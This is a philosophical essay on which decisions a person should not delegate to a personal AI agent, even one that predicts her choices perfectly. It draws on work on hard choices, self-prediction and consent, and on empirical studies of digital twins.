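# Decisions that should not be delegated even to a perfect predictive model of the person

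## What it means to delegate a decision, and what a perfect predictive model would be

To delegate a decision is to let someone else make it. Patients routinely let surgeons choose the technique, and investors let fund managers choose the shares. The usual worry is that the delegate will choose badly, either because he misjudges what the person wants or because he wants something else himself.

A personal agent is a program that acts for one person, its principal, for example by sending messages, buying, booking or signing. It may draw on a digital twin, a model that developers build from a person's data to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) describe twins that teach, advise and even negotiate for a human principal, and they expect that most people may soon have several acting for them. If the predictions were perfect, the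 agent would always choose what its principal would have chosen, which would remove the worry about bad choices on her behalf. Philosophers can then ask whether she should still make any decisions herself, and why.

Suppose Maria has a personal agent with access to her accounts, her correspondence and a model of her choices. It could renew her phone plan, consent to an operation, share her medical records with a research firm, pick one of two job offers, apologise to her brother, and settle the terms of her will. Suppose also that it would always do exactly what Maria would have done. Hardly anyone would object to it renewing the phone plan. The apology seems odd, and many people would find the operation and the will alarming. It is hard to explain what is wrong in these cases, since Maria would have chosen the same options herself.

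### What Maria could hand over

When Maria renews her phone plan herself, she chooses the plan, carries out the choice and owes the money. An agent can take over one of these without the others.

If Maria picks a phone plan and tells the agent to sign up for it, she has delegated only the sign-up, whereas telling it to "sort out the phone" delegates the choice as well. The line between the two is blurry because almost every instruction leaves something open. "Book the Friday flight to Lisbon", for example, still leaves the seat and the fare class to the agent. Whether Maria has delegated a decision depends on which options her instruction left open and whether she would care about the differences between them.

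In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, the bioethicist Ben Schwan distinguishes deciding from having authority over a choice, which helps describe the second case. A person decides when she forms an intention or makes up her mind about what to do, even if she is uninformed, imprudent or irrational. Her decision has authority, in Schwan's descriptive sense, if and only if it determines which option prevails. Delegating a decision transfers that authority. Maria may or may not have a view about phone plans after she hands the matter over, but her view no longer settles which contract she gets.

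Liability is responsibility for the result, usually in money. If the new plan has a penalty clause, the phone company will bill Maria for any penalty. She cannot shift the debt to the program, because it owns nothing, but a contract or a court might shift some of it to the firm that sold her the program.

Because these things come apart, the word "non-delegable" has four senses.

- In the *constitutive* sense, the act would not exist if another decided it. If an agent sends the words "I forgive you" and Maria has forgiven nobody, there has been a message but no forgiveness.
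- In the *legal* sense, the law gives the act no effect. Someone who holds a power of attorney, a document that lets her act for another person, can often sell that person's house, but a will that she made in that person's name would ordinarily be void.
- In the *ethical* sense, delegation is possible but wrong. A father could let an assistant decide whether he visits his sick son in hospital. The visit, or the absence, would be real enough, and most people would still think that he had failed the boy.
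- In the *liability* sense, the task may pass but the liability stays. An owner who hires a contractor for dangerous work beside a public road may, in some legal systems, remain liable to a passer-by whom the contractor injures.

When lawyers call a duty "non-delegable", they generally mean that the owner remains liable if the work goes wrong. Such a duty is no reason against letting an agent do the work. Conversely, a court might enforce a contract that Maria's agent signed even if she was wrong to leave the decision to the agent.

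Predictive accuracy also matters differently across the four senses. If forgiveness requires that Maria herself forgive, a program cannot do it for her, however accurate it becomes. A legislature, however, could change the legal rule about wills if prediction became good enough to justify the change. People disagree about whether accuracy makes any difference to the ethical sense.

### The perfect predictive model

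The idea of flawless prediction can be put exactly. Let *s* be a situation in which a choice arises, described in full: the options, what Maria knows, her state of mind, and the way in which someone puts the question to her. Let C(*s*) be the option that she would choose in *s* if asked. Let M(*s*) be the model's output for the same situation. The model is perfect when

M(*s*) = C(*s*) for every *s*.

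The definition concerns only the model's outputs. A detailed simulation of Maria's brain could satisfy it, and so could an enormous table that pairs situations with answers. The model does not have to share her reasons, or have reasons at all.

A perfect predictive model of a person reproduces her mistakes as well as her tastes, so its choices need not be good. If Maria would overlook the roaming charges on a phone plan and choose it, a perfect model of her chooses it too. An agent that noticed the charges and chose a better plan would, to that extent, be a worse model of her.

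The condition "for every *s*" is demanding because it covers illnesses that Maria has never had and jobs that nobody has yet offered her. It also assumes that there is always an answer to predict, which may be false where she has no settled preference. In most situations C(*s*) is counterfactual, because once the agent has acted without asking, nobody will ever observe what Maria would have said. Perfection in this sense is therefore an assumption made for the sake of argument, and no test could confirm it.

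Stipulating that the model is perfect rules out two ways of failing Maria. A human broker can misread her wishes, or steer her towards whatever pays him the larger commission. A perfect model can do neither, because an agent with a hidden lean towards the more expensive plan would sooner or later choose that plan when Maria would not have, and would then no longer satisfy the definition. The remaining objections concern how the choice was made: whether Maria gave permission, whether the choice counts as hers, whether she can answer for it, and whether she has lost something by not making it. Any objection that the stipulation removes was about poor prediction or divided loyalty, and better engineering or better incentives might meet it.

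Some practical dangers remain even with a perfect model. Someone has to collect the data about Maria, and someone else may steal it. A firm could also leave the model alone and advertise to Maria until she would choose the firm's plan. M(*s*) would still equal C(*s*) throughout, because both would change together.

### Three meanings of "would choose"

The formula is ambiguous. Suppose a patient needs a drug that doctors give by injection. She wants to recover and doesn't object to the drug, but if asked, she would refuse it purely from fear of needles. It is unclear whether a perfect model of her should return that refusal or the decision that fits her wish to recover.

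A program that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose could aim at the choice she would in fact make, or at the choice that best fits her values and commitments. Schwan raised this question in a 2024 commentary and favoured the second aim. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who want such a program built, agree with Schwan in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They think the program should disregard irrational fear, weakness of will and passing moods. For example, they say that doctors should not reject intravenous medication merely because a morbid fear of needles had kept the patient from consenting while she could. They add that the two choices are the same in most cases.

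A third target, the choice the patient would make after reflection, lies between the two. A(*s*) denotes her actual choice, R(*s*) her choice after reflection, and V(*s*) the choice that fits her values. For the patient who fears needles, A(*s*) is refusal and V(*s*) is acceptance. R(*s*) depends on how much she reflects. An hour with a leaflet might leave her fear untouched, while a month with a good therapist would lessen it. R is therefore a family of functions, and someone has to choose which one to use.

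V requires a separate decision about which of a person's attitudes are deep commitments. The fear of needles is an easy case because the patient would probably disown it herself. Schwan also discusses a man who would refuse a blood transfusion because of his convictions as a Christian Scientist. An outsider may think his refusal is no more reasonable than hers, but Schwan counts the conviction among the man's deep commitments, so here V(*s*) is refusal. A program that predicted V would need some way to distinguish a phobia from a religious conviction, and a record of past choices alone can't provide one, since it would show both as refusals.

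Schwan gives a more everyday pair of cases. Sally and Hugo are each late for a noon talk, each has recently started a low-carb diet, and a colleague texts to ask what lunch to pick up. Sally asks for the salad and Hugo for the hoagie. Sally's choice fits her diet, but Hugo's conflicts with his, and a colleague who brought him a salad could say that she was only being true to his commitments. Schwan thinks that in ordinary circumstances, if a person decides on a hoagie, someone who makes sure he gets a salad wrongs him.

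The two lunches raise two concerns that people both call autonomy. One, which Schwan calls authenticity, is that a person's life should follow her own deep commitments. The other, sovereignty, is that she should control what is properly hers to control. Enoch draws much the same distinction in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calling the first concern "nonalienation". Earp and colleagues' answer serves authenticity, and it suits their patients, who can no longer accept or refuse anything. Maria still can, so if her agent agreed to an injection based on her values at a moment when she would have said no, it would be overruling her, however accurate its model of her.

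For a principal who can still answer, the natural target is therefore A(*s*), and a perfect predictive model is one that correctly predicts her actual choices, including those she makes out of fear and her late-night purchases. Someone might sensibly prefer an agent that resisted her phobias, but she would then be asking for a guardian, which would need a justification other than its accuracy in predicting her choices.

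### How close real models come

No existing system is close to a perfect predictive model of a person. Park, Zou and colleagues describe the best-known attempt in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's material, without the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person. Two weeks later the participants repeated the questions and games, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

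The figure people usually quote from this work, 85%, comes from the 2024 version. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that it is a normalised score, not a rate of agreement. If a participant repeats 80 of her 100 answers after two weeks and the simulation matches 68 of them, the simulation scores 68/80, or 85%. Simulations given only demographic facts such as age, race and sex scored about 70% on the same scale.

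The current revision uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports raw agreement. With both interview and survey material, the simulations matched 72.8% of participants' survey answers, while participants matched 79.5% of their own answers when they repeated the survey. The simulations therefore reached roughly nine-tenths of human consistency, but this is less impressive than it sounds because giving everyone the most common answer would have matched 59.3%.

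The simulations did worse on the games, where the personal material brought no improvement and none of them did better than a guess that every player would make the average choice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites normalised scores from another version of the same research, which were also lower for the games (0.66) than for the survey (0.86). Maria's six requests are more like the games than the survey, because they are choices with consequences rather than opinions, so the headline figure probably overstates how accurately any agent acting for her would predict her choices.

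Peng, Gui and colleagues, a group centred on Columbia University, report a less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They used Twin-2K-500, a public collection of answers from some 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. The twins had looked strong on that collection's own test. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts their accuracy at 71.7%, about 87.7% of what the participants achieved on a retest, though the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects. Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs, and put the same questions to their twins.

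The accuracy score is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers already score 0.629 on this measure. The twins scored 0.748, and versions given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's, which shows whether a model distinguishes one person from another, improved with the fuller data, but only to about 0.20.

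| Test | With personal data | Demographics only | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | 72.8% | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: personality traits, correlation | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Park and colleagues: economic games, average error (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: new studies, accuracy score | 0.748 | 0.746 | – |
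| Peng and colleagues: new studies, correlation across people | 0.20 | 0.15 | – |

Peng and colleagues also found that a twin's answers were closer to what the same language model gave without any personal data than to what the person gave. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports something similar for personality questionnaires. Many models stayed near the population's typical answer, which can produce a low average error even when the answers reflect almost nothing about the individual.

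Park and colleagues checked their own simulations for this defect. They found it in simulations built only from demographic data, but not in those built from interviews and surveys, which agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. So richer material or a stronger model may fix part of what the Columbia group saw. The material is the more likely explanation, because the Columbia group got little improvement from trying other models, including Gemini 3 Pro. But the two teams also set different tasks. A well-known survey is an easier test than studies that nobody has run before, and an agent managing Maria's affairs would face many unfamiliar situations.

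The simulations in both projects were too rational. In the Columbia studies, twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions where the people they modeled did not. In the games of Park and colleagues, simulated players stayed closer to the highest-earning choice than real people did, however much the model knew about them. For a forecaster of A(*s*), this is an error, just as it would be to notice the roaming charges that Maria would have missed.

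On the retest, participants disagreed with their own answers from two weeks earlier about one time in five. Some of that will be inattention or vague wording, and some will be people changing their minds. Either way, a normalised score of 100% would still fall short of perfection. It would mean that the model predicts Maria's answers as well as her own answers from two weeks ago do, whereas M(*s*) = C(*s*) requires the answer she would give now. Error therefore remains an objection to any agent she could install today, and a serious one for decisions about the operation or the will.

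### Asking, confirming and acting

An agent with a predictive model of a person can work in three ways. It can *ask*, laying out the options and waiting for an answer. It can *predict and request confirmation*, telling Maria which job it expects her to take and accepting that offer only when she says yes. Or it can *predict and act*, accepting the offer without asking her, so that she learns of the new job only afterward.

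Maria decides when the agent asks her, but the agent decides when it predicts her answer and acts on it, unless she settled the matter in an earlier instruction. Confirmation is harder to classify. Earp and colleagues mention a medical proposal of this type, in which software would draft a person's advance directive, the document that sets out her wishes in case she loses capacity, and she would then correct or approve it. If she reads the draft and could easily change it, the decision is hers, and the prediction has only saved her some typing. If forty such requests arrive in a day and she approves each without looking, she still decides in the thin sense that Schwan describes, since she forms an intention and it takes effect. How much that thin decision is worth may differ between the phone plan and the medical records.

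Asking someone to confirm a choice can also change the choice. People tend to stay with an option that someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. If Maria has two job offers, C may take a different value when one is already ticked than when neither is. A perfect model would predict her choice correctly in both situations, but that doesn't settle which one the agent should put her in. Whoever designs the confirmation screen therefore has some influence over what she chooses.

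If we set that complication aside, the three ways of working produce the same phone plan, the same job and the same will. They differ only in what Maria has done by the end of the week. In the first case she has weighed the two offers and chosen, in the second she has at least approved a choice, and in the third she may not have known there was anything to decide.

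## Choices in which there is no settled preference to predict

The definition of a perfect model assumes that in every situation there is some option Maria would choose if asked. That assumption is safe for the phone plan. She wants good coverage at a low price, and she would pick much the same contract on Thursday as on Monday. The assumption may not hold for the two job offers. Maria could learn everything about both and still find that nothing she already wants decides between them.

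### The small-improvement argument

Suppose an engineering firm offers Maria $80,000 a year and a secure career, while a conservation charity offers her $55,000 for work she has long admired. She has met the staff at both and thought it over for weeks, and she doesn't believe that either job is better overall. It seems to follow that the jobs are equally good and that she might as well toss a coin.

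Then the firm adds $500 to its offer. If the jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money should settle the matter, just as one more gram tips a balanced pair of scales. Yet Maria is as torn as before. Let A be the firm's first offer, A⁺ its improved offer and B the charity's offer. Philosophers call the reasoning that follows the small-improvement argument:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
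2. A⁺ is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. By steps 2 and 4, if A and B were equally good, A⁺ would be better than B. Step 3 denies this, so A and B are not equally good.

Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz gave early versions of the argument, and the philosopher Ruth Chang built a theory of hard choices on it. She calls a choice hard when neither option is better and the two are not equally good. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies her theory to software. Its example is a choice between working as an accountant and working as a musician, and again a $500 raise does not settle the choice.

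The argument doesn't show how the two jobs compare. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang replied in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her reasoning can be adapted to Maria's choice. A dreadful version of the charity's job, unpaid and in a condemned building, would be plainly worse than the firm's job, so the two would be comparable. That version could then be improved by small steps until it became the real offer. Chang finds it implausible that one small step, such as a few dollars or a new window, could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. The real offer must then also be comparable with the firm's.

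A critic can object that this resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. John Broome argued in 1997 that the supposed hard choices are cases of vagueness. "Better than", like "bald", has no sharp boundary, so it may be neither true nor false that the firm's job is better. Donald Regan, writing in the same year, thought that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, and that people in Maria's position can't tell which.

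If Regan is right, there is a correct answer that a well-informed adviser could find. A perfect predictive model of Maria still wouldn't find it, because it would reproduce her ignorance. If Broome is right, more research may not help, and Maria has to choose even though her reasons don't settle the choice. In practice that is very close to the situation Chang describes, so the argument about delegation doesn't depend on whether parity is a fourth relation.

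### Committing to an option

Chang's second, bolder claim is that when the reasons for each option leave the matter open, a person can commit herself to one of them, and her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. If Maria committed herself to conservation work, the fact that the charity protects wetlands would count for more in her decision than it did before, and she would have most reason to take its offer. Chang contrasts this with drifting, in which someone takes a job because her parents approve or because it came up first, without committing herself to it.

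Kozlovski compares ordinary decisions to detective work, where there is a right answer to find, and hard choices to writing the next line of one's own story. He accepts that a programmer could easily write an algorithm to pick a job for Maria, but he thinks she would give up the power to shape who she is if she used it. He argues mostly against software that claims to know the best option, and it is less clear what he should say about software that only picks what she would have picked.

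It is also unclear how a commitment could create a reason. In 1987, Michael Bratman made a related objection to the idea that intending to do something gives a person a reason to do it. If it did, someone could make a foolish plan sensible just by adopting it. Chang's theory partly answers this objection, because it allows commitments to create reasons only where the other reasons don't settle the choice. Maria couldn't make it reasonable to accept a third job that was worse than both offers in every way just by committing to it. But this restriction doesn't explain how commitments create reasons in the cases where the theory says they can.

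Chang's critics can describe the same event with fewer assumptions. On Raz's view, reasons make both jobs eligible and the will then selects one, without adding a reason. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed in 2008 that two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Maria may then come to prefer the charity without any special power. If Chang is right, Maria's commitment creates part of what makes the charity the right choice for her. If Raz or Rabinowicz is right, the only new thing is her selection or her preference. All three agree that nothing settled the matter beforehand.

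### Preferences that depend on the question

Chang's cases involve someone who has thought hard and found no best option. Psychologists have described a more ordinary way to lack a preference, in which people work out what they want only when asked, and how the question is asked affects what they conclude.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic evidence in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. One bet in a pair might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people said they would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they set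 a price and on the chance of winning when they choose which bet to play.

Maria might pick the charity when asked where she wants to work, but the firm when asked how much salary each job is worth giving up. A perfect predictive model would get both answers right, since it takes the wording of the question into account. But if the agent acts without asking her, "what she would choose if asked" has no single meaning until someone supplies a wording, and whoever supplies it decides where she works.

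This problem is limited, because people's tastes in familiar things are fairly stable. Maria is unlikely to want a phone plan with no coverage at her house, however the question is worded. Slovic and others who study constructed preferences write mostly about unfamiliar or complicated choices, where people must trade one kind of good against another. Choosing a career fits that description better than choosing a phone plan.

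### Choices that change the person who judges them

Other choices unsettle preferences by replacing them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about most. Her main example is having a first child. Paul argues that before the birth, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and can't rely on her present preferences to judge the outcome, because the experience may change them.

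Suppose that Maria, who is childless, is deciding whether to have a child. A perfect model could predict her future better than Paul's would-be parents can predict theirs, because it would have to be right about every situation, including those that arise only after a birth. But it might predict that five years later she would be glad to have had the child if she became a mother, and equally glad to be childless if she did not. In either case she would endorse the life that had shaped her, and the model contains no third version of her who could judge between the two. Even if only one of these future selves would be glad, Maria would still have to decide how much weight to give now to the opinion of someone with such different concerns.

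Paul doubts that people can settle such questions with data about others and still choose in the way that matters to them. She suggests that a person may choose parenthood partly to discover who she will become. A perfect forecast of Maria's later opinions would take away part of that discovery, though it wouldn't tell her what being a parent is like.

An agent could still predict what Maria would do. She may well have an answer now, however poorly equipped she is to give it, and a model can then correctly predict A(*s*), her actual choice. But transformation casts doubt on the idea of V(*s*), the choice that fits her values, because her values before and after may favor different choices.

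### Predicting a decision while making it

An older puzzle is whether Maria could use a forecast of her own choice. *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (Hampshire and Hart, 1958) distinguishes two ways a person can be certain of what she will do. She may have evidence, as when she knows she will sneeze, or she may have made up her mind for reasons, in which case her certainty comes with the decision. While Maria is still choosing between the jobs, she does not yet have the second kind of certainty. If she sought the first kind by studying her own habits, she would be treating her acceptance of a job as something that will happen to her.

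Replying to a later statement of Hampshire's view, Isaiah Berlin agreed that people often predict their own behaviour to avoid a hard decision, but denied that they always do so for that reason. A man may sincerely resolve to stand by his friend and still warn him that, given his own past failures of nerve, he will probably run away. The blogger JLS (2011) reproduces Berlin's essay, with interjections, in *Why Grice connects with Hampshire and Hart*. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, gives an example of the evasion: a friend says that he will probably gamble away a windfall and insists that he is only reporting what anyone who knows him would expect. Something is wrong with the friend's attitude, because what happens to the money is up to him.

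Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that a prediction and a decision answer different questions. Anyone can use evidence to predict whether Maria will take the charity job. Whether she should take it is a question about the reasons for doing so, which only Maria can settle by deciding. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. Believing them doesn't get you walking, and for you to walk intentionally, they must also make you decide to walk.

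Hieronymi denies that being certain of a decision prevents someone from making it. In one of her cases, a woman's closest friend is sure that the woman will adopt a child, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement. She admits that she will adopt, but she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, and she still has to make the decision. As she gradually comes to see them that way, her confidence in her friend grows. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that a person's efforts cannot change, such as her eventual death. The adoption is certain only because the woman is going to decide on it.

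In the same way, if Maria's agent tells her that she will take the charity job and then waits, she can be sure the forecast is right and still decide for herself. She loses the decision only if the agent accepts the offer without asking her.

In a technical version of this dispute among decision theorists, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a person can't assign probabilities to her own options while she is deliberating. One of their arguments is that her bets wouldn't reveal such probabilities. If someone offers Maria $100 should she take the charity job, she can win the money by taking it, so her willingness to bet reveals how much she wants the job and the money, not how likely she thinks she is to take it. Rabinowicz examined these arguments critically in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and Hájek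 (2016) rejected the thesis altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Even if Levi is right, his thesis restricts only what Maria can believe while she deliberates, so a program observing her from outside can still assign probabilities to her options.

Telling a person what she is predicted to decide can invalidate the prediction. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a super-scientist who can calculate from the state of a man's brain what he is about to decide. If the scientist gives the man a description of the part of his brain that controls breathing, the man may breathe faster as he reads, but the scientist can allow for that in advance. The difficulty comes when the description covers the part of the brain that will take it in, because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date. MacKay concludes that the description may be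 valid for the scientist as long as he keeps it to himself, but that the man would be wrong to believe it.

A forecast of which job Maria will take is much coarser than a description of her brain, and it might easily remain true after she hears it. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the situations in which the agent has told her that she will choose A or B, respectively, and let C(*s*) be her choice in situation *s*. The announcement of B is accurate if C(*s*_B) = B, as it would be for many people on many days. But suppose Maria hates being predictable, so that C(*s*_A) = B and C(*s*_B) = A. Whichever job the agent names, she takes the other. The model is still perfect, since it correctly predicts what she will do after each announcement, but neither announcement would be true.

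Announcing odds would help only if she reacts smoothly to them. Let *p* be the announced probability that she takes B, and *f*(*p*) the real probability once she has heard it. If small changes in *p* always produce only small changes in *f*(*p*), then *f*(*p*) = *p* for some value of *p*, and the agent can truthfully announce that value. The forum post *Fixed points and free will* describes how she could escape this by choosing one option outright when the announced odds are roughly even and choosing at random when they are lopsided. Her behaviour then changes abruptly as *p* changes, so there may be no probability the agent can truthfully announce.

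So MacKay's argument raises a problem for an agent that predicts Maria's choice and asks her to confirm it, because a contrary principal would refuse whatever the agent proposed. It doesn't show that a perfect model is impossible. An agent that acts on its prediction without telling her avoids the problem, but it keeps from her what it has worked out about her.

### A predicted commitment, a made one and a coin

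One reply to Chang is that a perfect model would predict the commitment too. If Maria would have thought for another week and then committed to conservation, C(*s*) is B, and the agent will accept the charity's offer. The small-improvement argument doesn't rule this out. It shows that the value of the two jobs doesn't settle the choice, but a prediction can draw on anything that influences Maria, including her mood and the order in which she considers things.

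The reply fails if there is no fact about what she would choose. Her deliberation might depend on a genuinely random event, so that she could live the same week twice and end up in different jobs. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers a stronger claim, that a free agent's choice may sometimes be unpredictable even with full information and no random procedure. Philosophers have not resolved whether either happens, which is a question about human brains and free will. If either does, C(*s*) has no value in those situations, and the best possible model could give only odds, say 60% for the charity. An agent that then picked at random using those odds would be gambling on her behalf rather than choosing what she would have chosen.

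Suppose instead that the model correctly predicts that Maria would commit to the charity, and the agent accepts the charity's job. On Chang's theory, the extra reason to take that job would come from Maria's committing to it, and she hasn't. The fact that she would have committed if asked doesn't supply the reason, just as the fact that she would have run a marathon doesn't make her fit. The two jobs are therefore still on a par when the agent signs, and it has picked a good option but not one she had most reason to take.

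Someone who favours delegation can answer that Maria will soon commit to the job chosen for her. She learns on Friday that she works for the charity, likes the idea, and commits to it by Monday. This may often happen, and if it does, the loss is small. But she could do the same after a coin toss. If both jobs are good and she could commit to either, a coin would serve nearly as well as the model. The model's advantage is that it always selects the job she was disposed to choose, which a coin would do only half the time. This makes her more likely to commit to the job, but she still might not, because committing to a job she is considering differs from committing to one already chosen for her.

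In *Heads or Tails* (2021), Steven Levitt studied people who were stuck on decisions such as whether to leave a job and who let a website toss a coin for them. Those whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they reported being happier than those whose toss favored carrying on as before. So leaving a choice to chance need not turn out badly for people who are undecided. But the volunteers were free to ignore the coin, so those who followed it had still made that decision themselves.

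An experiment published by Tali Sharot and colleagues in 2010 suggests why that might matter. People picked between two holiday destinations that they believed were appearing on a screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed only meaningless symbols, so the pick couldn't reflect a real preference. They later gave a higher rating than before to the destination they thought they had picked, but ratings did not rise this way when a computer had made the pick. Rating a hypothetical holiday is very different from committing to a career, but the result is a reason to doubt that Maria would take to a job her agent had accepted as readily as to one she had accepted herself.

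Parity alone doesn't make a choice worth making oneself. Thai food and Italian food may be on a par for Maria tonight, and another dollar off the Thai menu may leave her just as undecided, yet she gives up almost nothing by letting the agent order. Kozlovski rejects the idea that high stakes make a decision unsuitable for AI, and he is right that people sensibly delegate some high-stakes decisions. A hard choice seems worth making oneself only when the commitment would shape later decisions. The choice between the two jobs meets that condition, and so does the decision whether to have a child. Maria's will might meet it if she is torn between leaving her house to a niece and leaving it to the charity. A medical decision might too, if one treatment offers more years and another offers more comfortable ones. The choice of phone plan doesn't, and neither does any choice, however grave, in which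 her settled values clearly favour one option.

In the cases that do meet the condition, the agent can still accept the job, and the contract will be just as real. But it can't commit Maria to the work in Chang's sense, because a commitment that someone else makes isn't hers. Only the commitment is non-delegable in the constitutive sense. Readers who side with Raz will find even this too strong, since on his view the agent has merely picked one of the options that Maria's reasons left open. If Chang is right, Maria can repair much of the loss by committing afterwards, though by then the firm will probably have given its job to someone else.

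## Consent: whether a predicted yes can stand in for a given one

Consent raises a problem for a personal agent even when Maria's preferences are settled. Suppose she would let a university use her medical records for diabetes research but would never let an insurer see them. A model could learn both preferences. If the university asks for the records and her agent releases them without consulting her, the university gets what she would have given it, but it is less clear that it has her consent.

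In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide which data an AI agent may use, and built a model to predict those decisions. Participants' decisions depended on the context, but within a context each person tended to decide consistently and much as the others did. The model's predictions were correct 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high. Better engineering could reduce the errors, but the argument from consent, if sound, would apply even to a model that made none.

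### Consent as a normative power

When Maria invites a neighbour to dinner, he is allowed to walk into her kitchen. Without the invitation, he would be trespassing. Philosophers call her ability to give this permission a normative power, meaning that she can change rights and duties by an act meant to change them. Consent usually lifts a duty, while promising, another normative power, usually creates one.

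In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that people have the power to consent because they could not live autonomously without it. If someone's permission made no difference to what others were allowed to do with her belongings, she would not really own them. He admits that the explanation doesn't go very deep, since having the final say over something is almost the same as having the power to consent to it.

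The case against acting on a prediction has five steps:

1. Some acts, such as operating on Maria or releasing her medical records, are permissible only with her consent.
2. Consent changes what others may do only if she gives it.
3. A prediction that she would consent is not a giving of consent.
4. By steps 2 and 3, someone who acts on the prediction alone acts without her consent.
5. By steps 1 and 4, he acts wrongly, however accurate the prediction.

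Step 2 follows from the idea of a power, which has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch offers the comparison of a thirsty person, who gets no relief from water that would have been there under other conditions.

Step 1 would be too strong as a general rule, because some duties bind people who haven't agreed to them. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) describes a plane crash after which a flight attendant tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says so that they can help the injured. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is under her authority anyway, because his refusal is wrong. He does not extend this to touching a person's body. Even if you ought to let someone touch you, they normally may not do so until you agree. Maria's operation clearly falls under this exception, and the release of her records probably does too.

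### A state of mind or a communicated act

Step 3 depends on what a person has to do to consent, which philosophers disagree about. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude, which can exist without anyone else learning of it. On this view, the surgeon only learns from Maria's signature about a permission that already exists. Tom Dougherty, whom they were answering, argues that a person must both have the attitude and communicate it. Manson, in *Permissive consent*, also looks to behaviour but doesn't require speech. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for a blood test has presumably consented to it.

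Dougherty's *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* discusses a case that is uncomfortable for the view that consent is an attitude. Sue wants Sam to have sex with her, but also wants to tell him that she isn't consenting. He ignores her resistance, and she is delighted. Alexander and colleagues grant that Sam acted culpably if he believed there was a significant risk that she was not consenting, and that a court might fairly punish him for an attempted assault. But if consent is an attitude, she may have been consenting. An agent with a perfect model of Sue could have told Sam what she inwardly wanted, and it is hard to believe that this would have entitled him to ignore her refusal.

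Even the attitude view doesn't fully support Maria's agent. Bolinger's *Moral Risk & Communicating Consent* lists the attitudes that supporters of the view have proposed, including intending that the other person do the thing, deciding that one has no moral complaint against it, and acquiescing in it. Maria can hardly do any of these before she has some idea of the request. If she has never heard of the diabetes study, she doesn't yet have the attitude that the model predicts she would form.

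If Maria had instead read about the study last week and decided she had no objection, then on the attitude view the permission would already exist and the agent would merely be reporting it. On a view like Dougherty's, the university would still have no permission until Maria communicated it, and a message from her agent would count only if she had told the agent to send it.

A model can also correctly predict consent that would be invalid if given. As Enoch points out, someone who hands her wallet to an armed robber gives him no right to it. If Maria's employer demanded her medical records and she would agree for fear of losing her job, a perfect model would predict a yes. Courts and ethics committees examine the conditions under which a person consented, and anyone relying on a prediction would have to examine the conditions under which the person would consent.

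### When hypothetical consent counts

The best-known attack on hypothetical consent is Ronald Dworkin's 1973 criticism of John Rawls's theory of justice, which derives fair principles from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. In his example, he owns a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A buyer on Wednesday can't hold him to the price he would have accepted on Monday.

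A perfect model would correctly refuse to sell on Wednesday, because Dworkin himself would refuse by then. But if the buyer had approached Dworkin's agent on Monday, the agent would have sold the painting without his knowing about the sale. He would also have lost the painting if the buyer had asked him in person, but then he would have made the bargain himself.

Enoch agrees with Dworkin about contracts but thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters. His first example is an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but she surely would if she could, and this seems to be at least part of why the transfusion is permissible.

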